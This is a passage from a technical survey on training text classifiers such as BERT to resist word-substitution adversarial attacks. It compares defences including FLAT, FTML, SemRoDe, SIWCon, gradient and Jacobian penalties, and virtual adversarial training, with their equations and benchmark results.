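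Adversarial training does not reliably remove such differences. Chen and Ji ranked the words in each text and in its attacked version by their contribution to the model's prediction, measured with integrated gradients. On AG News, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.8% to 30.7%, but the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.39 to 0.25.

### One importance score per word

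Chen and Ji's defence, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance score $\phi(w)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the model keeps each word's embedding with probability $\phi(w)$ and otherwise sets it to zero. At test time it multiplies the embedding by $\phi(w)$. A word has the same score in every sentence.

The loss contains the cross-entropy on clean and attacked texts, as in adversarial training, plus a penalty on each word $x_i$ that the attack replaced with $x'_i$:

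$$\gamma \sum_{i:\, x_i \neq x'_i} |\phi(x_i) - \phi(x'_i)|$$

If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and its substitute "marvelous" has 0.4, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum. A further term, with weight $\beta$, rewards uncertainty about which words to keep. This pushes most scores towards 0.5, so only a few words stand out as important or unimportant.

The penalty equalises the weight given to two words, even if they support different classes. "Good" and "bad" could both score 0.9 without being penalised, so the model still needs the labelled loss to learn which class each word supports.

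The tests compared FLAT with only one other defence, adversarial training with the same number of attack rounds. FLAT did better in every combination of model, dataset and attack, but the margins varied widely. Under TextFooler on SST-2, BERT scored 5.6% with adversarial training and 12.4% with FLAT, while a CNN scored 2.5% and 37.1%. On AG News, BERT gained less than two points.

FLAT doesn't need access to the attacker's full candidate set, but it compares only the word pairs that its training attack produced. Because the scores apply in every context, a pair learned from one review also helps in another. Chen and Ji trained BERT on TextFooler examples and tested it against six other attacks, where FLAT's accuracy was 0.8 to 5.1 points higher than that of adversarial training. Accuracy was still often low, such as 15.9% under PWWS.

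Some of the results are erratic. The CNN reached 42.6% under PWWS after training on TextFooler examples but only 14.8% after training on PWWS examples, although a model would normally do best against the attack it trained on. Chen and Ji's results from removing parts of the loss are also odd. An LSTM on SST-2 scored 17.8% with the full loss and 10.0% without the importance penalty, which suggests that the penalty matters. With both extra terms removed, FLAT should behave almost like adversarial training, yet it scored 8.4% and adversarial training scored 12.4%. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect the training run more than the method.

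### Moving synonyms together in embedding space

FTML (Fast Triplet Metric Learning), from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, works at the earliest possible point, the word embeddings. The name refers to a loss on three items: an anchor, something that should lie close to it and something that should lie far away. One could use whole texts as the items, but a text has too many synonym variants to cover. FTML uses single words instead. For a word $w$ with synonyms $S(w)$ and an equally limited set $N$ of random words from the dictionary, the penalty is

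$$\frac{1}{|S(w)|} \sum_{w' \in S(w)} \|v(w) - v(w')\|_2 \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min\big(\|v(w) - v(\tilde{w})\|_2,\, \alpha\big) + \alpha$$

where $v$ gives a word's embedding. The first part pulls synonyms together. The second pushes random words away until they are a distance $\alpha$ apart, after which only the distance to the synonyms still counts. Training adds this penalty, averaged over the words of each text, to the ordinary classification loss. It needs no adversarial examples.

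After training with FTML, "substantial" lay on average 0.0004 from one group of its synonyms, 3.85 from a second group that relates to another of its senses, and 6.69 from a group of unrelated words. In the approximation $J\delta$ for the change in output, FTML shrinks the shift $\delta$ that a synonym swap causes and leaves the Jacobian $J$ alone. Words with several senses link unrelated groups of synonyms, which would all collapse together without the second part of the loss, which uses random words. Clean accuracy was lowest when that part was switched off by setting $\alpha$ to zero.

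The experiments compare FTML with SEM, a synonym encoding method, and with ATFL and ASCC, two defences that match outputs. The table shows percentage accuracy under PWWS on 1,000 test texts per dataset. Wang and colleagues had not adapted ATFL to BERT.

| Dataset and model | No defence | SEM | ATFL | ASCC | FTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 0.6 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 0.2 | 61.9 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
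| IMDB, BERT | 16.6 | 72.3 | – | 65.1 | 81.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 6.8 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 65.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 12.2 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 67.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 20.7 | 64.6 | – | 66.4 | 70.0 |

For the CNN on IMDB, the strongest competing defence was interval bound propagation, at 75.9%. FTML lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about one point on IMDB and two on Yahoo! Answers. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN kept higher clean accuracy with ATFL (72.5%) than with FTML (69.4%). FTML adds little training time. One pass through the IMDB training set took BERT 12 minutes with FTML, compared with 11 for normal training and 100 for ASCC.

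These figures rest on the strong assumption that attacker and defender use the same candidate sets, with at most eight words within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors. FTML had therefore already merged nearly every pair of words that an attack could swap. This probably explains why the choice of attack made so little difference. On Yahoo! Answers, for example, BERT scored 70.0% under all four attacks.

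FTML needs one vector per word, so its designers added whole words to BERT's vocabulary of tokens. On IMDB, accuracy under PWWS was 81.2% with the 50,000 most frequent words included, but only 64.7% with 30,000. An attacker whose synonyms come from another source would find a different kind of gap in coverage, but the paper does not test such an attack.

### Aligning clean and attacked texts as groups

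Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, work near the other end of the network. Just before its final classification layer, BERT represents a text by a single vector of 768 numbers. Formento and colleagues found that the vectors of attacked texts form clusters of their own, away from those of clean texts, while the classifier has learned its boundaries from the clean ones. Their defence, SemRoDe (Semantic Robust Defence), adds a penalty on the distance between the two groups to the cross-entropy on clean texts. Their preferred measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

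$$\mathrm{MMD} = \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\,[\varphi(h)] \Big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is a text's vector, and $\varphi$ converts it into a larger set of features so that comparing the two groups' averages also picks up differences in their shape.

The penalty compares the clean and attacked texts as groups, so it can miss changes to individual texts. Suppose each text were represented by a single number, and an attack moved one review from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 0. The clean and attacked groups would be identical, so the penalty would be zero. If one review were positive and the other negative, the classifier would now get both wrong. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty ignores classes and that this might limit robustness.

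They generated attacked texts by running an existing attack once, at the start of training, on 10% of the training set. Rerunning the attack in every round did not significantly improve the results. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on short film reviews after training with TextFooler examples, alongside the best of six other defences for each attack.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | SemRoDe |
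|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 21.2 | 31.4 | 37.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 32.6 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| TextFooler | 13.8 | 20.0 | 39.0 |
| TextBugger | 5.8 | 11.0 | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 86.0% for the undefended model. The gains were even larger with RoBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 54.8%.

SemRoDe makes a much weaker assumption about the attacker's candidate set than FTML does. It needs examples from a word-substitution attack, but not necessarily the one it will face. The candidate lists of these attacks overlap little. For a given word, TextFooler's list and the WordNet list that PWWS uses share on average only 1.6% of their combined entries, so the protection must come from something other than shared synonyms.

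The result still depends on which attack generates the training examples. On AG News, BERT trained with PWWS examples had an accuracy of 45.0% under PWWS, below the undefended model's 56.2%. Training with TextFooler examples gave 77.0%. Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 500 texts, and do not explain why training with PWWS examples failed.

They also tried attacks that differ more from the training examples, including some that an attacker who knew about the defence might choose. These are the percentage accuracies for BERT on film reviews:

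| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box word swaps, guided by gradients | 55.6 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Inserted characters | 48.0 | 45.8 | 58.8 |
| Inserted punctuation | 36.0 | 34.6 | 51.0 |
| Word swaps, particle swarm search | 13.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 |
| Word swaps, beam search | 15.6 | 23.6 | 28.2 |
| Word swaps, plain greedy search | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.4 |

The white-box result is weak evidence because an attacker who can compute gradients should do more damage than one who can't, yet this attack left the undefended model at 55.6%, whereas TextFooler reduced it to 13.8%. Formento and colleagues also expect no protection against embedding shifts that don't correspond to a real word, because training never includes them.

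The gain against inserted characters is more surprising, since SemRoDe trained only on word swaps. Formento and colleagues say it may support their view that the representations of attacked texts occupy a different region from those of normal texts. If typos and synonyms shift a text's representation in similar directions, aligning one kind of attacked text with clean text would also help with the other.

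All the training examples came from TextFooler, which ranks the words by importance before it replaces them. When the attacker instead used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates, or a greedy search without the ranking, SemRoDe's accuracy fell from 39.0% to about 28% (last two rows). Formento and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the training examples and suggest using more positions, orders and substitutes. Raising the number of candidate substitutes per word from 50 to 100 also lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 39.4% to 32.6%. None of these attacks targets the alignment itself, for example by looking for attacked texts whose vectors stay inside the clean group of the wrong class.

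SemRoDe's gain may not come entirely from the alignment term, because SemRoDe also froze the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers. Those layers stayed trainable in the undefended model and in ordinary adversarial training, and the paper includes no run with frozen layers but no alignment.

### Spreading the influence across words

Most of the attacks above begin with the words that matter most to the prediction. In *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023) try to counter this with SIWCon, a method that trains the model so that no word matters much more than the others.

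SIWCon first scores each word by the length of the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the word's embedding. The top 40% count as important and the bottom 40% as unimportant. It then makes two shortened copies of the text $x$: $a$, which lacks a random selection of important words, and $b$, which lacks a random selection of unimportant ones. The added loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(a,b)} + e^{s(x,a)} + e^{s(x,b)}}{D}$$

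where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two sentence representations divided by a constant. $D$ adds up the corresponding terms between $x$ and the other texts in the batch, including their shortened copies, plus a fixed term for $x$ itself. The loss falls when the three versions of a text resemble each other and differ from the other texts. Researchers call this type of loss contrastive.

SIWCon requires neither adversarial examples nor a candidate set, but it assumes that the attacker changes important words first. Its training pairs are also less natural than synonym pairs. "This film is terrible" and "This film is" do not mean the same, yet the loss pulls their representations together. In practice this did little harm, and clean accuracy fell by about one point on average.

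On short film reviews, SIWCon raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.3% to 30.7%. Adversarial training on TextFooler examples raised it to 34.7%, and combining the two raised it to 40.0%. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, SIWCon alone raised accuracy from 9.7% to 60.3%. Averaged over three models, three datasets and both attacks, accuracy was 6.9% with normal training, 17.5% with SIWCon, 33.6% with adversarial training and 41.0% with both. SIWCon is therefore more useful alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

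The importance scores account for less than half of the gain. When Zhan and colleagues removed words at random, BERT still reached 22.3% under TextFooler and 38.7% under DeepWordBug. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to cope with missing words of any kind. The tests also include no search that ignores word importance, so they don't challenge the main assumption.

*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) trains the representation without labels, using a contrastive loss. It makes two copies of each text by replacing words at random, then attacks one of them to make a third. The attack picks the words to which the contrastive loss is most sensitive and replaces them with suggestions from BERT, after a synonym dictionary has filtered out antonyms. Training pulls the representations of all three versions together and pushes those of other texts away. A small classifier then learns the labels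 on top of the frozen representation.

On AG News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 16.6% with normal training, 38.1% with the random copies alone and 45.1% with SCAT. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.2%. Replacing the attacked copy with a third random one still gave 44.4% under TextFooler, so the attack during training added only 0.7 points on this test. Under BERT-Attack without an antonym filter, SCAT reached 31.7%, compared with 36.8% for the random copies alone. Wu and Yeung attribute this to the attack's unnatural substitutions, which resemble random ones.

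### How this compares with matching outputs

The FTML experiments contain the only direct comparison between aligning representations and aligning outputs. FTML beat ATFL by 2.6 to 17.5 points in the table above, and the same researchers had worked on both methods, so a careless reimplementation of ATFL is unlikely to explain the margin. But the margin applies to an attacker whose synonyms are known. FTML trains on the complete synonym list of every word it meets, whereas ATFL trains only on the swaps that its attack selects. FTML would lose this advantage if the attacker used other synonyms.

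When word substitutions come from a known list, good embeddings seem to be nearly sufficient as a defence. A normally trained Bi-LSTM scored 80.2% under PWWS on IMDB when it used frozen embeddings that FTML had trained for a CNN. Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect with ASCC's embeddings, so part of the effect of output matching may also occur in the embeddings.

The comparison is missing for the deeper layers, since Formento and colleagues did not test logit pairing or a KL term. They left these out because Wang and colleagues had found such losses ineffective on text, but the results of ATFL and ASCC count against that reason. TRADES may have failed on text because it has no labelled loss on the perturbed text. SemRoDe also lacks such a loss, yet it improved robustness in most settings, which is some evidence against that explanation.

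FLAT and SIWCon were compared only with adversarial training, so their results show that internal penalties can add to its benefits, but not that they work better than penalties on outputs. Researchers have since compared internal and output penalties more directly in large language models, where the internal penalty matches activations (covered in a later section).

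## Penalising the gradient with respect to the input

A gradient penalty limits how fast the loss or output changes as the embeddings change. It needs only the clean text, whereas most of the defences described so far also need something to compare with it, such as a perturbed version or a list of synonyms.

### The first-order argument

Let $x$ be all the embeddings of a text joined into one long vector, and let $\delta$ be a small shift. As in FGPM's estimate for a word swap, the loss after the shift is approximately

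$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$$

An attacker wants the last product to be as large as possible. If the length of $\delta$ may not exceed $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by pointing $\delta$ along the gradient, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2$. With a gradient of length 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the worst shift adds about 0.1 to the loss, and halving the gradient halves this increase.

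The right measure of the gradient's size depends on the attacker's limits. Attacks on images can usually change each pixel value separately by up to $\epsilon$. The largest increase in the loss is then approximately $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalises this sum in an image classifier. For embeddings, researchers mostly use the gradient's ordinary (Euclidean) length.

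### Penalties on the loss and on the outputs

The oldest penalty of this kind is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients, working backwards from the loss through the layers. Double backpropagation adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y)\|_2^2$$

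Drucker and LeCun penalised the input gradient to improve accuracy on unseen data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, later used the idea as a defence. They found that it raised robustness at least as much as adversarial training did, and that combining the two raised it further.

The alternative is to penalise the derivatives of all the logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, and Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, both use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its length:

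$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i} \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

This penalty does not involve the label, so it also works on unlabelled text. The chain rule connects it to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^\top (p - e_y)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The loss gradient is therefore a sum of the Jacobian's rows, each weighted by the model's current error on the corresponding class.

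Jakubovitz and Giryes also estimate how far an input can move before the predicted class changes. To first order, the shortest such distance $d^*$ satisfies

$$d^* \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k \neq y} |z_y - z_k|}{\sqrt{2}\, \|J\|_F}$$

The numerator of the estimated distance is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Minimising the cross-entropy increases this margin, and the penalty reduces the norm in the denominator. Doubling the margin or halving the norm doubles the estimated distance.

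On handwritten digits, their penalty reduced the average norm from 0.14 to 0.03 on clean images and from 0.19 to 0.06 on attacked ones. Adversarial training left it at 0.14 on clean images and reduced it from 0.19 to 0.14 on attacked ones.

### Estimating the Jacobian from random projections

One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number. An exact calculation of the Jacobian therefore needs one pass per class, which is prohibitive for ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random direction $v$ of length one in the space of the $K$ logits. They differentiate the single number $v \cdot z$ and use the fact that

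$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\; \mathbb{E}_v \left[ \left\| \frac{\partial (v \cdot z)}{\partial x} \right\|_2^2 \right]$$

Suppose a model has two logits, and the two rows of its Jacobian are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1. The Jacobian's squared norm is $9 + 1 = 10$. The estimate is $2 \times 9 = 18$ if $v$ selects the first logit and $2 \times 1 = 2$ if it selects the second. Other directions give values in between, and the average over all directions is 10.

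The estimate from a single draw can be far off, but the errors partly cancel across the examples in a batch. With batches of 100 digit images, one draw per image trained a network almost indistinguishable from one trained with the exact norm. The penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Under attack, the network did better than one trained adversarially with a simple one-step attack.

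The saving matters far more for a language model, which has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, than for most of the text classifiers discussed so far, which have between 2 and 14 classes.

### The cost of differentiating twice

Ordinary training differentiates the loss once, with respect to the parameters $\theta$. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training must differentiate it again to find out how to change $\theta$:

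$$\nabla_\theta\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2^2 = 2\, \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

The matrix of second derivatives has a row for every parameter and a column for every input number, so it is much too large to store. The software computes only its product with the gradient, in three steps:

1. Run the text forward through the model to get the loss.
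2. Go backwards from the loss to the embeddings, and record every operation on the way.
3. Go backwards again through the records of both earlier steps, this time to the parameters.

The Jacobian penalty needs the same steps, with $v \cdot z$ in place of the loss.

The extra memory holds the records from step 2, which ordinary training doesn't keep. Ross and Doshi-Velez list this larger computational graph as a drawback and warn that some software cannot compute second derivatives for every operation.

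In their experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long as normal for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for a larger image network. Jakubovitz and Giryes limit the extra time by training normally first and adding the penalty only in a second phase.

This is still far cheaper than a search for perturbations such as ASCC's.

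### How confidence lowers the loss gradient

A penalty on the loss gradient has a loophole, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. Take a two-class model that gives the correct class the probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

where the weight vector $w$ has length 2. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p)\, w, \qquad \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2 = 2\,(1 - p)$$

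The gradient has length 1.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.95$, so the squared penalty falls by a factor of 100. The weights $w$, which determine how much the score $w \cdot x$ changes when the embeddings shift, are the same in both cases. Training could raise $p$ without changing $w$, for example by scaling up all the embeddings. That would also move synonyms further apart, so the model would be no better protected against a word swap.

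The penalty can even fall while the model becomes more sensitive. Suppose a text has $w \cdot x = 1$, and training makes $w$ five times as long without changing its direction:

| | Weights $w$ | Weights $5w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Length of the gradient of $w \cdot x$ | 2 | 10 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

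An attacker needs the same shift as before to change the answer. With the longer weights, a shift of 0.5 straight towards the boundary raises the loss by 0.69, about 20 times as much as the gradient predicts.

The same thing happens with more classes, where the loss gradient is $J^\top (p - e_y)$. As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, $p - e_y$ goes to zero, and so does the gradient, however large the Jacobian is. A penalty on the derivatives of the probabilities has the same problem. In the two-class model, the derivative of $p$ has length $2p(1 - p)$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.095 at $p = 0.95$.

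Penalising the gradient of the logits instead closes this loophole. In the table, the gradient of $w \cdot x$, the gap between the two logits, grows from 2 to 10 when the weights grow. As with logit pairing, the model could still lower the penalty by shrinking all its logits, but this would make it less confident, which the cross-entropy discourages. With a penalty on the loss gradient, high confidence lowers both the penalty and the cross-entropy, so neither discourages it.

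It is less clear how much the loophole matters in practice. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained an ImageNet model with a loss-gradient penalty and no attacked images. Under attack, the model reached 92% of the accuracy achieved by the best adversarial training. Its training took 60% as much computation as adversarial training with a three-step attack. The test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, so the gain probably did not come from confidence alone. A later section covers cases where overconfidence did make text models look more robust than they were.

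### An early test on sentence classifiers

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, brought the idea to text before most of the word-substitution attacks existed. Their classifier is a CNN that slides 384 filters over the sentence and keeps only the highest value of each. These 384 values form a vector $h$, and a final softmax layer turns $h$ into class probabilities. The training loss is

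$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \right\|_2$$

Li, Cohn and Baldwin take the derivative with respect to $h$, not the word embeddings, and leave the input itself for later work because words are discrete. They justify the penalty with an argument about the Jacobian of the outputs, but they penalise the gradient of the loss, which can be small just because the model is confident in the correct label.

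Training can also lower the penalty without making the model less sensitive to changed words, because the penalty doesn't cover the step from the words to $h$. If training doubles the filters' outputs and halves the weights of the final layer, the penalty halves but every prediction stays the same.

The tests used four datasets: film reviews (MR), subjective and objective sentences (Subj), customer reviews of products (CR) and a three-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). To simulate typos and unknown words, Li, Cohn and Baldwin randomly replaced each test word by a special symbol, with a probability of up to 30%. They compared the penalty with dropout, a common technique that sets random parts of $h$ to zero during training. The table shows percentage accuracy at the settings they judged best overall, a dropout rate of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.01$.

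| Dataset | Words masked | Neither | Dropout | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0% | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| MR | 30% | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Subj | 0% | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Subj | 30% | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| CR | 0% | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| CR | 30% | 77.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| SST | 0% | 84.1 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| SST | 30% | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

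With 30% of the words masked, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, dropout by 0.5 and the two together by just over 1. Li, Cohn and Baldwin report that their method gave the best result in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and noise level. However, this count compares the best of five settings that include the penalty with the best of three for dropout alone, and many of the margins are a few tenths of a point. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy, which fell to 82.2% on unaltered SST sentences with $\lambda = 1$.

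They also trained the classifier on one kind of review and tested it on another. When it was trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews, accuracy was 67.5% without regularisation, 71.0% with dropout and 71.1% with the penalty. In the other direction, the figures were 61.0%, 62.1% and 62.5%. Dropout gave most of the penalty's improvement in both cases.

The penalty lengthened training only slightly, from about 30 minutes to between 35 and 40, probably because the derivative has to pass through only the final layer to reach $h$.

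These results say little about resistance to attacks. The masked words were random, and random changes do much less damage than a deliberate search.

### Later work on text

Text researchers did not widely adopt gradient penalties. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) treats gradient and Lipschitz penalties as methods from other fields, because text is discrete, and lists penalties on embeddings and on predictions as the common choices for text. Researchers who did train text models with gradient penalties often had other aims. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, combined a loss-gradient penalty with virtual adversarial training so that the words a model highlights as important would better reflect how it makes its predictions. Training with all their loss terms took 2.1 times as long as normal.

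Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested Jacobian penalties on much larger models. These included BERT, three sizes of OPT and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the last two being families of language models from Meta. Their method, JacHess, penalises the representation at every layer, with derivatives taken with respect to the embeddings:

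$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k \Big( \|J^{(k)}\|_F + \sum_{d \in D^{(k)}} \|H^{(k)}_d\|_F \Big)$$

$J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$. The Hessian $H^{(k)}_d$ contains the second derivatives of one number $d$ in that layer, so it measures how quickly that number's gradient changes. This is useful because a small gradient at the clean text gives little protection if it grows a short distance away. Hessians take a lot of computation, so JacHess estimates them for only about ten randomly chosen numbers per layer.

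Jukić and Šnajder corrupted 20% of the tokens in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Compared with normal training, a Jacobian penalty on the logits alone raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and JacHess raised it by 2.6 to 9.1 points. Part of this gain reflects a better model overall, since LLaMA-2 scored 86.8 on uncorrupted text with normal training and 89.5 when JacHess also used unlabelled text. JacHess also made the predicted probabilities more accurate, so its benefits are unlikely to come from overconfidence. However, Jukić and Šnajder did not search for the most damaging changes when they corrupted the text.

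Tests of such penalties under word-substitution attack are therefore very rare. Only one published comparison, a trial on BERT covered in the next section, seems to test a plain gradient or Jacobian penalty on a text model in this way.

Some researchers aim for guarantees instead. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. This keeps the Jacobian's largest stretching factor at or below $L$ everywhere, whereas a small Jacobian at the training texts does not rule out a large one elsewhere. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), both on a related tool called growth bounds, aim to certify that a prediction stays the same for every combination of permitted synonyms.

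The usual Lipschitz constant assumes continuous inputs, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that it does not directly apply to text. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) replace the distance between embeddings with the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Their method, LipsLev, divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so the whole classifier's constant is at most one. If each edit can change the predicted class's lead over the other classes by at most 1, a lead of 3.2 guarantees that three edits cannot change the answer.

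The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still describes LipsLev as a first step into language. LipsLev's guarantee suits typos better than synonyms. Turning "terrible" into "horrific" takes five character edits, as does turning it into many words with quite different meanings.

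## Matching predictions under small shifts of the word embeddings

Gradient and Jacobian penalties measure sensitivity through derivatives at the clean text. A more direct way is to shift the embeddings slightly and compare the predictions before and after. Virtual adversarial training is a consistency term that makes this comparison for the small shift that changes the prediction most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues developed it for images in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), mainly to improve accuracy on unseen data when few examples have labels. On text, it needs no list of synonyms because the shifted embeddings don't have to match real words.

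### How the search works

Let $x$ again be all the embeddings of a text joined into one vector, and let $p(x)$ be the model's prediction. The penalty is the largest KL divergence that a shift $r$ of length $\epsilon$ or less can cause:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + r)\big)$$

As in VAT-D's search for token swaps, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean text. Instead of sharpening the clean prediction, Miyato and colleagues start the search from a slightly different point:

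1. Compute the prediction $p(x)$ on the clean input.
2. Add a tiny shift in a random direction. Its length in their experiments was one millionth.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the KL divergence with respect to the shift at this point.
4. Rescale the gradient to the allowed radius, so that $r = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.
5. Compute the prediction at $x + r$ and add its KL divergence from $p(x)$ to the training loss.

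The last step treats $p(x)$ and $r$ as constants, so unlike a gradient penalty, the method never requires differentiating a gradient. The method needs three backward passes, one for the search, one for the classification loss and one for the penalty. Repeating steps 3 and 4 would make the search more accurate, but Miyato and colleagues found no substantial improvement from this.

Suppose a two-class model $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$ with $w = (4, 3)$ makes a clean prediction of 0.9, and the random shift is 0.01 along the first axis. This shift is longer than in practice, to make the numbers easier to see. It raises the probability to 0.9035. The gradient of the divergence is the rise in probability times $w$, or about $(0.014, 0.011)$. Rescaling the gradient to a radius of 0.2 gives the shift $(0.16, 0.12)$, which raises the probability to 0.961 and produces a divergence of 0.035.

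If the random shift had pointed the other way, the search would have ended at $(-0.16, -0.12)$, where the probability is 0.768 and the divergence is 0.059. A one-step search can therefore end on the side where the model becomes more confident and the penalty is smaller. Adversarial training on embeddings avoids this because it follows the gradient of the labelled loss, which always points towards lower probability for the correct class.

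### Why random noise is weaker

Random perturbation training leaves out the search. It adds a random shift of length $\epsilon$ and penalises the KL divergence there. For small shifts, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the shift. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix measure how fast the divergence grows along each of $D$ perpendicular directions, with $D$ the number of inputs. The two penalties are then approximately

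$$\text{worst shift: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random shift, on average: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i$$

In a two-class model only one eigenvalue is above zero, so with 30,000 input dimensions the average random penalty is one 30,000th of the worst-case penalty. A larger weight could make up for the difference, but the random penalty would still vary widely between draws. Miyato and colleagues give this instability as one reason why searching for the worst-case shift works better. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, the error rate was 6.81% with random shifts and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training.

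### First use on text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied an earlier version of the method to the word embeddings of an LSTM. A model could learn embeddings so large that a shift of any fixed size would have little effect, and a gradient penalty could be weakened in much the same way. To prevent this, they normalised the embeddings to mean zero and variance one across the vocabulary, giving frequent words more weight.

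They did not intend the method as a defence. A shifted embedding does not correspond to any word, and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they proposed it only as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. On IMDB, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the error rates were:

| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 7.39 |
| Random shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78 |
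| Adversarial training on embeddings | 6.21 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.91 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training set contained fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and almost eight million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled texts outweighed the classification loss, so training favoured stable answers over correct ones. Adding adversarial training, which uses the labels, lowered the error to 16.6%.

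The effect on the embeddings gives some reason to expect protection against word swaps as well. After normal training, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because both words fit the same grammatical positions, but after virtual adversarial training it was the 21st. The nearest neighbours of "great" also moved closer to it. The shifts had an effect similar to counter-fitting, although the training used no information about which words were synonyms.

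### SMART and the limit on updates

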